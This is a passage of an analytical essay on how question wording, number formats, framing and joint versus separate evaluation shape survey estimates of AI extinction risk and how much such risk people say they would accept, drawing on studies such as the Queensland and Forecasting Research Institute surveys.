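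Both explanations predict much the same result for extinction. Extinction is frightening to imagine and has no obvious price, so people may respond similarly to a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The explanations differ more in the remedies they suggest. Calmer descriptions should help if fear is the cause, but if people struggle with the arithmetic, they need something they can calculate with, such as expected deaths.

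### How much weight a small risk receives

Economists and psychologists often describe reactions to probability with a weighting function. It converts a stated probability, *p*, into a decision weight, *w*, which is how much the probability influences a choice. This weight differs from a perceived probability because a person can know that a chance is 1% and still act as though it were higher.

The best-known version comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. For losses, their formula is

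*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / [*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

For a 1% chance, *p*^0.69 is 0.0417 and (1 − *p*)^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of just under 0.04, so a 1% chance of a loss counts about as much as a 4% chance would if people weighted probabilities at face value.

For a one-in-a-million chance, the formula's denominator is almost exactly 1 and the weight is about 0.000072, which is 72 times the actual probability. Cutting a risk from 1% to one in a million divides the probability by 10,000 but the weight by only about 550. A person who followed this formula would react to tiny risks far more strongly than expected deaths would justify, and would be less reassured by each further improvement in safety.

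The first of these calculations is much more reliable than the second. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their curve to the choices of 25 graduate students among money gambles with probabilities between 1% and 99%. Their data don't cover a chance of one in a million, where the choice of formula makes a large difference. A rival curve from Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998), with its parameter set to a typical value of 0.65, gives a 1% chance a weight of about 7%, fairly close to Tversky and Kahneman's 4%. It gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 0.4%, more than 50 times theirs.

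Many people may also treat a tiny risk as zero. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". McClelland, Schulze and Coursey saw both reactions when participants bid for insurance against an unlikely loss of real money (*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, 1993). Some bid nothing, and others bid much more than the expected loss.

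An average would misrepresent both groups. If half of a sample ignored a one-in-a-million extinction risk and the other half found it intolerable, a poll would show 50% acceptance. Pollsters might then report a divided public, even if both halves valued human survival equally and differed only in whether they took such a small probability into account.

### Wording effects among experts

As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the reference odds on its superforecasters or its experts, who might be expected to have firmer numbers in mind. The superforecasters could at least write very small percentages, since their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. However, FRI's background material for the tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have influenced people without a settled view.

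The clearest evidence about experts comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks about future milestones in two formats. Some respondents get a year and give the probability that the milestone will happen by then. Others get a probability, such as 50%, and say how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely to have happened. A perfectly consistent person's answers would agree across the two formats. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the choice of format affected answers to every prediction question.

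Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance after 34 years, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years. Grace and colleagues did not know which wording was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave a 50% chance by 2047.

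Respondents gave a date of 2116 when asked about the automation of every occupation, 69 years later than when asked about every task. Wording may not explain the whole gap. Respondents to the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the technology, although the question asked only when automation would be possible.

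Wording had less effect on estimates of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The medians were 5% in general and 10% for loss of control in both 2022 and 2023, and the general median was still 5% when the question added a 100-year limit.

The medians were 5% and 10%, but the means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few respondents answer differently. Across the three wordings, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, and the median becomes 10% once that share passes half.

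AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues from these results that the 5% figure is robust. It adds that researchers who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the figure does not depend on people who were already worried. This is a good answer to the charge that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part, but a weaker one to the FRI result, because none of the question wordings included reference odds. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, but think numerical training may reduce it. They also note that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This doesn't settle the matter, because thinking about AI, even for years, doesn't necessarily teach someone to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

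Another critic, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Supplying that detail could itself change the answers. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) studied how an outcome seems less likely when people see the probability of each separate route to it. This happens because each number is small, even though the probabilities add up. Much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers, and Ingendahl and colleagues suspect that these people misread the information.

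AI Impacts has handled wording effects by keeping its alternative wordings and assigning them at random. This shows how much the wording matters and keeps the results comparable over time. Answer formats also vary between surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists its use of ranges instead of free numeric answers among the possible reasons a Harvard audience gave far higher estimates than AI researchers.

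Researchers can misreport the answers even to a carefully worded question. In its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, FRI asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had matched each of several scenarios. Its report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this, and FRI changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. An expert could have given that answer while being certain that progress would be rapid, if they expected most colleagues to disagree.

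Not every survey finds a difference. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel. Half the questions gave a date and asked for a probability, and half gave a probability and asked for a date. The median forecasts did not differ significantly. The comparison is imperfect because people given a probability could not answer "never", but it shows that researchers have to test for wording effects in each survey.

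### Format in questions about tolerance

A pollster can ask people to fill in the highest chance of extinction they would accept, or can state a chance and ask whether they would accept it. These experiments used both types of question, and the evidence suggests that percentages would make people look more tolerant in each. If people fill in the number, someone who would accept only a very low risk might write 1% when asked for a percentage but 1 in a million when asked for odds. If the question states the risk, more people would probably accept 1% than 1 in 100, because the percentage feels smaller.

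These are predictions, because no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned the number format in a question about acceptable extinction risk. It is also unknown how much the format affected related answers, such as the required likelihoods that Coleman and colleagues collected in percentages.

Such an experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could randomly vary the format and the reference examples separately, and include a few rare events with known odds to find out which respondents can use small numbers. For yes-or-no questions, they could follow the advice of Schneider and colleagues and give each risk in more than one format, keeping the denominator the same throughout. A choice between 10,000 in a million and 1 in a million is easier to follow than one between 1% and 0.0001%. But denominator neglect may make 10,000 in a million look worse than 1%, so this version would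 also need testing against others.

Researchers should also ask people for the risk they perceive and the risk they would accept in the same format. If the format changes accepted risk as it changed the FRI estimates, the ratio of perceived to accepted risk may be more stable than either number. Someone who puts AI-caused extinction at 2% and would accept 0.2% might, when asked for odds, put it at 1 in 30 million and accept 1 in 300 million. In both cases she wants AI to be ten times safer, but a regulator who set limits from her answers would get two that differ by a factor of 600,000.

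## Experiments on how the outcome and the alternatives are described

A question about acceptable risk describes a bad outcome and, explicitly or implicitly, an alternative to it. Changing either description can change people's answers even if the probability stays the same.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students in the United States and Canada to imagine a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme.

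Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people choose differently because the wording changes their starting point. "Saved" leads people to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" leads them to start from none and count losses. Either way, each further life makes a little less difference to them than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Likewise, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 deaths for certain.

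The effect is one of the more reliable in psychology, and *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* counts hundreds of papers that report it. The effect is usually smaller than in the original study. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) gave the disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020. The standardized effect size was 0.69, compared with 0.60 in an earlier replication with 6,344 people. The effect was slightly larger among people who were more worried about the virus, but it had no detectable relation to how carefully people said they were trying to limit its spread. The disease problem may therefore reveal little about how people behave in a real epidemic.

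### Whether the two versions state the same facts

Critics of the disease problem object that the two versions do not give readers the same information. "200 people will be saved" does not state what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. A reader could also take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. Someone who read the sentences this way would have good reason to like the first programme better when it is described by lives saved than when it is described by deaths.

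In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested this objection on 1,697 American adults, using problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some participants read the usual half-descriptions, while others read both halves, for example that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The table compares his results with those of the original study and with the shares from the 2020 survey in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*.

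| Share choosing the certain option | Described as gains | Described as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% |
| International survey, 2020 | 66% | 37% |
| US adults, usual wording | 76% | 52% |
| US adults, both halves stated | 75% | 65% |

Complete descriptions cut the gap from 24 percentage points to 10. More than half of the effect in this sample therefore seems to come from what the usual wording leaves out, which largely supports the critics. DeKay thinks the remaining gap arises because a phrase like "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved". Most earlier studies with complete descriptions found no effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants.

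DeKay also described only one side of each option, and the answers changed far more. In terms of the original problem, when some participants read that one programme would save 200 people and that the other had a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, only 11% took the gamble. When others read that 400 people would die under one programme and that the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die, 82% took it. All these statements accurately describe the same two programmes, so a pollster could shift answers more by choosing which facts to leave out than by swapping "saved" for "die".

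### "99% survive" and "1% die"

Suppose one survey describes an AI system that leaves "a 99% chance humanity survives" and another describes one that leaves "a 1% chance everyone dies". The two statements are logically equivalent, but they may suggest different things to readers, so comparing them may not be a pure test of equivalence framing. Humanity would survive a disaster that left only a few thousand people alive, but someone who reads "humanity survives" probably imagines life going on much as before.

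Medical research suggests that people would accept more risk if a question gave the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rather than the chance of one happening. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a higher risk of immediate death. Radiation was the choice of 18% of people when they were given the chances of surviving, and 44% when the same figures were given as the chances of dying.

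The disease problem supports another prediction, about how surveys describe the alternative to AI. A survey can present going without AI as a certain gain ("everyone alive today is safe from it") or a certain loss ("millions will go on dying of diseases it could have cured"). People take more gambles to escape a certain loss, so the second description should make them more willing to risk extinction. If a survey described the AI risk in terms of deaths and the alternative in terms of loss, the two descriptions would have opposite effects on respondents' willingness to accept the risk, and the theory doesn't predict which effect would be stronger.

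No published experiment seems to have varied survival and extinction wording in a question about how much risk people would accept. The closest is in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025). Participants played the head of an organisation with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three possible disasters, any of which would end humanity. In one experiment, 783 people saw how likely each disaster was and how far spending would reduce that chance. In another, 797 people saw how likely humanity was to avoid each disaster and how far spending would increase that chance. The average allocations in the two experiments were strongly correlated (0.83), and Elga and colleagues concluded that the wording had made little difference.

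This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The two groups took part two months apart, and people weren't randomly assigned to them. The correlation also shows only that the same disasters tended to get the larger shares of the money. Other figures suggest that the wording had some effect. The correlation between people's allocations and the best possible ones was 0.74 with the disaster wording but 0.52 with the survival wording. In a model fitted to the choices, the weight people gave to how dangerous each threat already was fell by about two thirds with the survival wording. Perhaps that wording made the most dangerous threats seem less urgent. In any case, deciding how to divide a safety budget is quite different from deciding whether to accept a risk.

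Descriptions of safety measures can also change how much people value them. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people will value cutting a risk from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 2% to 1%. They cite a study in which people considered a vaccine that would cut their risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains. An AI company could exploit the same preference. "We have eliminated the risk from AI-designed viruses" would probably impress people more than "we have halved the risk of extinction", even if both accurately described the same work.

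### How much worse extinction seems than near-extinction

Researchers who survey the public about extinction assume that respondents are thinking of extinction, rather than a disaster that kills an enormous number of people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test how far people distinguish the two. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

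The first difference is four times as large as the second if only deaths are counted. Parfit thought the second was greater, because only extinction rules out recovery and all the lives that might have followed. Schubert and colleagues say that people who agree with him find extinction "uniquely bad". Few people agreed with him when they read the plain question, but four other versions of the question raised the share who did.

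| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | UK adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| With a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

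Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate victims. The zebra and sterilisation versions make those victims less prominent, and more people then attend to the loss of the species, though the rise for sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. The reminder told participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but would have none if everyone died. The plain question already implied this, so participants who changed their minds after the reminder had probably not been thinking about humanity's future.

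The happy-future version, by contrast, combines emphasis framing with invented facts. Participants read that war, crime and depression would disappear if humanity survived, and a person can reasonably find extinction worse if it would prevent a utopia. The high shares therefore do not show what people think about losing the actual future, which participants in an earlier part of the study expected to be only slightly better than the present.

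The answers people gave after the reminder may not be their real opinion, because the reminder mentioned only considerations that make extinction look worse. A reminder in the other direction could have pointed out that people who never exist cannot miss anything. Still, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which supports treating the answers as real opinions. Schubert and colleagues did show that answers to the task reflect a real commitment. Among people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad when they read the plain question.

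These results suggest that survey respondents who accept "a 1% chance of human extinction" may be judging it as little worse than a 1% chance that most people die. They also make it hard to predict how people would answer if the question described a wonderful future. The description would make extinction seem a greater loss, but it would also make the gamble more attractive if AI were the way to reach that future.

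Some respondents do not consider extinction bad. Coleman and colleagues asked about this in two American samples, and in both, about 7% said that extinction within 100 years would be good and roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. These respondents might accept a high risk without wanting anything in return, so researchers who ask about risk tolerance should also ask whether respondents think the outcome is bad.

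### Asked alone and asked beside other problems

Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one thing by itself, from joint evaluation, in which they judge several side by side. The two can produce very different results, which may be why 62.7% of Americans in Coleman and colleagues' research made extinction risk the very highest priority when asked about it alone, while another group ranked it sixth of eight issues.

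These figures do not come from a controlled comparison. The first is from 185 people in July 2022 and the second from 251 people in March 2024. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and many of the 62.7% might have agreed just as readily that health care should be the very highest priority. Still, such a large gap is unlikely to be due entirely to the passage of time or a tendency to agree.

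Sixth place also describes most participants' views poorly, because many apparently ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, with the average in between. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, the largest for any of the eight issues. Random ranking would have produced about 2.3, so the answers must have clustered towards the two ends. Participants agreed much more about health care, which came first.

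The way a survey groups the alternatives may matter as well. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans to compare funding work on extinction risk with funding "other areas of government", such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where scores above 4 favoured the work on extinction risk. Participants considered the three areas as a group and did not have to rank extinction risk below any one of them.

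Joint evaluation is usually the better guide when the choices draw on the same budget, because it shows people what they would be giving up. It can also reveal mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices about money, and 73% picked the same pair of options. Together, these options gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair they turned down gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. All 86 students in another group chose the better pair when they saw the totals.

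A respondent who judges each new AI model separately might make a similar mistake, approving a series of small risks whose total she would reject. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete packages of safety measures, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk. Surveys could ask about whole plans for developing AI instead of one system at a time.

### Stated thresholds and actual priorities

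Joint evaluation doesn't explain why people rank extinction so low given how likely they think it is. Coleman and colleagues compared how likely people think extinction is this century with how likely they say it would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority.

| Median answer | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability of extinction | 5% | 15% |
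| Required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

The two countries' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so there is little evidence here that Chinese respondents think differently. In both countries, most people's answers implied that extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority. In the United States, 92% said humanity could act to reduce the risk at least slightly. The median American respondent thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11%.

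However, these thresholds do not seem to determine what people think. In the same sample of 185, 62.7% called extinction the very highest priority and 71% set thresholds above their own estimates. These shares add up to 134%, so at least a third of participants must have given both answers. They said that preventing extinction should come first, but also that it should come first only if extinction were more likely than they thought it was.

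Coleman and colleagues tried to change these thresholds by first asking about a city of one million, which cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. If only deaths mattered, the threshold for the world's 8 billion people should be 8,000 times lower than the one for the city. Even someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should then have a threshold of about 0.01% for humanity. The median of 9.5% is still far above that, so the preliminary question made people only a little more consistent with this standard.

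Since the lower thresholds barely affected priorities, Coleman and colleagues doubted that people set priorities by comparing a risk with a threshold. Their experiment is a weaker test of this than it appears, because it gave few people a reason to change. The share of people whose own risk estimate reached their threshold rose only from 25% to 37%. If that extra 12% had each raised their priority for extinction by two points on the seven-point scale, the group average would have risen by about a quarter of a point. The researchers found a difference of 0.1, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so they cannot rule out a quarter-point effect.

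In their other experiment, some of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. One exercise described an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill so many people that preparing for it was worth the cost. A clear majority solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method in the rest of the survey.

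| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Median perceived probability | 12% | 5% |
| Priority of extinction (−3 to +3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The training was meant to show that even a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve priority. It had no detectable effect on thresholds or priorities, but it more than halved the perceived probability of extinction. As a result, the share of participants who put that probability below their own threshold for making extinction the top priority rose from 61% to 77%. Perhaps working through low-probability examples made participants more willing to use small numbers, much as reference odds did for the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that participants did not know how to apply the method to extinction.

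Together, the two experiments suggest that people's priorities can depend on what a survey has just led them to think about. In January 2023, people who had not considered the city gave extinction an average priority of +0.54, which puts it above current problems. In March, people without training gave it −0.68, which puts it below them. This difference of 1.2 points is far larger than the effect of the city question or the training, even though both experiments recruited Americans through the same website and used a similar scale. The reason may be that the January survey had just described a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, while the March survey began by asking how likely extinction was. This is only a guess, because people were not assigned to the two surveys at random.

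Researchers who ask for the highest extinction risk people would accept should expect the same problem. A respondent might set the limit at 1% and then approve of a project that she thinks carries a 5% risk, or oppose one that she puts at 0.1%. Researchers can check for this by asking respondents for their limit, their estimate of the actual risk, and whether development should go ahead, then seeing whether the three answers are consistent. If the stated limits don't predict opinions on development, they are a poor basis for regulation.

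### Acting, refraining and the default

People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The best-known evidence comes from a question about how much risk people would tolerate from a vaccine. In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Ritov and Baron asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which people would still vaccinate their own child.

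Anyone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000. Most people set a much lower limit, averaging about 5 in 10,000 among those who were reluctant. They would rather leave the child exposed to the larger risk than cause a death by acting. But in 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that such studies had not convincingly shown any general reluctance to vaccinate, and most people in their own experiments favoured vaccination. The size of the bias therefore probably depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

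People also tend to prefer the arrangement they already have. In a 1991 study, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked customers of a Californian electricity company to choose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply preferred the service they had, and only about 6% wanted a supply with frequent power cuts at a 30% discount. But 58% of the customers who already had frequent power cuts also preferred their existing service, and only about 6% would pay 30% more for the reliable supply. Some of them may have adapted to the power cuts, for instance by buying generators. Even so, a survey of either group alone would have given a misleading picture of how much unreliability people will tolerate.

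A power cut is a minor harm, and a parent who refuses a vaccine is deciding about one child, so the same tendencies may not apply to extinction. If they do, people should tolerate less risk when a question describes AI as something society might decide to build than when it describes AI as already under way and something society might stop. Noetel's Australian survey included both kinds of question. One question was whether people would accept a 1% catastrophic risk in return for large benefits, where refusing leaves things as they are. The other was whether they would support a ten-year delay, where development goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The two questions differ in too many other ways for a comparison of the answers to show the effect of the default.

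A proper test would keep the risks and benefits the same and change only what happens if nobody acts. It would also have to account for the risks of going without AI. Someone who believes that AI could prevent a pandemic may see a delay as a decision that lets people die, while someone else may see it as declining to take a risk. Unless the question states what would happen during the delay, respondents will have to guess and will compare AI with different alternatives.

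## Surveys that ask how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

The University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence appears to be the most direct attempt to ask the public about its tolerance for AI catastrophe. Researchers questioned 933 Australians for it in 2025. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, summarised the results in the article that earlier sections drew on.

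| What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be compared with commercial aviation | 94% want it to be at least as safe |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse |
| A 10-year delay in advanced AI that cuts catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |

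All four results suggest a cautious public, but they imply very different limits. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, according to Noetel. For AI extinction to cause no more expected deaths than that, its probability would have to be below about 1 in 53 million per year, or 1 in 700,000 between now and 2100. A 1% risk is 7,000 times the second figure, and half of the sample did not refuse it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of participants must have said they wanted AI to be as safe as flying and also not refused a 1% chance of catastrophe.

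These people may have had sensible reasons for both answers. The 1% risk came with enormous benefits, and the aviation question was about "AI systems", which may have made people think of chatbots and self-driving cars. Few people know how many passengers die each year, so most participants probably didn't have a number in mind when they chose aviation as the standard. They may have meant that someone independent should test AI, license it and investigate its failures, as happens with aircraft. Nine in ten participants said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust in AI, which fits this reading.

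### What each question offered

Aviation is an unusually demanding comparison. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, roughly 8,000 times as many as commercial flights. If the researchers had asked about cars, most Australians might well have said that AI should be at least as safe as cars, and the result could have been reported as a standard 8,000 times weaker. A respondent who wants AI to be perfectly safe would agree with either statement. The 94% figure therefore shows that very few people would accept less safety than aviation provides, but not how much more they want.

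The 1% question describes a favorable trade. For a 40-year-old who expects to live another 45 years, a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill her at once lowers her life expectancy by about five months, while the promised benefit adds almost 20 years. If she cared only about the length of her own life, she should accept any risk up to about 31%.

Half the sample turned down a 1% risk. Some of them may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits, so they were judging a worse bargain than the question described. Others may think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, or may care more about humanity's survival than about their own extra years. The question also combines two benefits, a stable climate and a longer life, so the answers don't show which one appealed to people. Researchers could find out by offering different groups one benefit, both or neither.

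Noetel paraphrases the questions and does not give their order, which could greatly affect the answers. A 1% risk would look enormous to someone who had just read that a flight carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death, but small to someone who had just considered cutting a risk from 5% to 0.5%.

The delay question has a different weakness: it includes a benefit of waiting but, at least in Noetel's summary, no drawback. About 60 million people die each year, and some supporters of AI expect it to prevent many of those deaths. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves an expected 36 million lives. A ten-year delay would lose more lives than it saved if AI could have prevented more than about 6% of deaths during those years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that threshold rises to about 60%. Participants who supported the delay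 may have made a good choice on either assumption, but they had to weigh the drawbacks of waiting without being told about them.

Support fell from 80% to a smaller majority when the delay was longer, so some participants took the length of the delay into account. With a 50-year delay, most people now over 40 would die before advanced AI arrived and would get none of its benefits. Those who still supported the delay may care a great deal about later generations, or may expect little good from AI.

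The available answers limit what such questions can show. A person who refuses a 1% risk might accept 0.9%, might accept only one in a billion, or might reject any risk at all. Unless "no risk would be acceptable" is a separate answer, researchers cannot identify the people who reject all risk. Without a "don't know" option, undecided people have to pick a side. The Queensland researchers forced a choice in at least one question, which asked whether the government would regulate AI too little or too much. 74% chose too little and 26% chose too much, but the results don't show how many were undecided, and many Australians have probably never considered the subject.

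### How AI became 4,000 times riskier than flying

Noetel writes that AI is "at least 4,000 times" riskier than the aviation standard Australians want, or 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the figures. Neither article shows the calculation, but forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament give nearly the same numbers.

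Noetel says expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. In the tournament, which counted the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, the superforecasters' median was about 2% and the specialists' was 12%. Both figures include the chance of extinction, which the superforecasters put at 0.38% and the specialists at 3%.

For the superforecasters, a 0.38% chance of 8 billion deaths gives about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.62% is the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, which adds 13 million if it kills exactly a tenth of humanity. Spread over the 75 years to 2100, the total of 43 million is about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the 150 deaths from flying. The same calculation with the specialists' forecasts gives 4.2 million deaths a year, about 28,000 times the deaths from flying. Noetel's comparison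 with five Dreamliner crashes a day matches the superforecasters' total, since five crashes a day with about 320 people on each aircraft would kill about 580,000 people a year.

If this is how he did it, the calculation is reasonable but relies on several assumptions. It uses expected deaths, which leave out future generations and don't distinguish a small chance of everyone dying from regular crashes. It assumes the smallest possible death toll for catastrophes that humanity survives, so it may understate the danger. It also treats people who want AI to be as safe as aviation as having set a limit of 150 deaths a year, which very few of them can have intended.

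Noetel describes the forecasters as people with "proven track records", which is true of the superforecasters but not of many of the specialists whose forecasts produced the higher figure.

The table uses the superforecasters' forecasts throughout and assumes an average flight lasts two and a half hours. The choice of unit changes the comparison far more than these assumptions do.

| What is compared | AI risk divided by flying risk |
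|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and chance of dying on one flight | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths worldwide per year | 3,900 |
| One person's risk per year, if she takes one return flight | 1,100 |
| One person's risk per year, if she takes 100 flights | 22 |
| One person's risk per hour of exposure | 0.6 |

The first row compares a risk over 75 years with a risk over a few hours, so it exaggerates the difference. The last row makes AI look safer than flying, but only because it spreads the AI risk over every hour of people's lives, including sleep, which doesn't reduce the total risk. Deaths per year is the fairest of these units because it compares the same people over the same period. Counting all the deaths up to 2100 would give the same ratio.

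Even when risk is measured in deaths per year, the comparison depends on which hazard and whose forecast the researcher picks. The superforecasters' estimate of 580,000 deaths a year is half the toll from road crashes. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes an estimate below 0.01% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and an extinction risk of 0.01% by 2100 would make AI about 70 times as deadly as aviation. The college graduates who read a list of reference odds put AI-caused extinction at 1 in 30 million, which would make AI about 40 times safer than aviation. AI is therefore "at least" 4,000 times riskier than aviation only if the superforecasters' estimate is a lower bound, and many people would dispute that.

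### Refusing 1% and waiting for 30%

If half of Australians refuse a 1% risk, their median limit for that bargain is about 1%. In the American survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median respondent said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it should be society's top priority. The surveys asked different questions, so these figures don't show that Australians are 30 times more cautious than Americans.

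The same person could easily give both answers. Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant that has a 1% chance of exploding and destroying the town. Most residents would probably refuse, even if the company promised jobs and lower taxes. But if the plant were already there, the same residents might not want the council to put preventing an explosion ahead of the hospital and the schools unless an explosion were much more likely. Making safety the top priority would take money from services they already rely on, while refusing the plant would only mean going without benefits the town never had.

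The question format may also have widened the gap between the two numbers. The Queensland researchers asked people to react to a 1% risk that the researchers had chosen. Coleman and colleagues asked people to name a percentage, and people often name large round ones. If both teams had asked an open question about the maximum acceptable risk, the difference between the two countries might have been small. Asking the same people both questions would show how often someone who refuses 1% also waits for 30%. If many people did both, that would confirm that the two numbers measure different things.

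### Asking national security officials for a limit

Few surveys seem to ask for the maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. Aaronson's 2% was his own answer to a question he posed himself. Participants in the 1978 rating study, which covered nuclear power and other technologies, gave a safety factor instead of a probability.

One exception comes from a survey of American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026 from 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government.

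The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. They also gave the highest chance they would personally accept to continue pursuing American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

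Asking each person for both numbers improves on the Queensland questions, because it shows whether people who believe the risk is high also tolerate a high risk. But the 61% includes participants who find the risk acceptable by their own standard, such as someone who put it at 5% and would accept 5%. There may be many such ties, because people like round numbers. If a fifth of the participants gave the same figure twice, only 41% would think the risk too high. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one passage that most participants think the risk already exceeds their limit, but this does not follow from the 61%.

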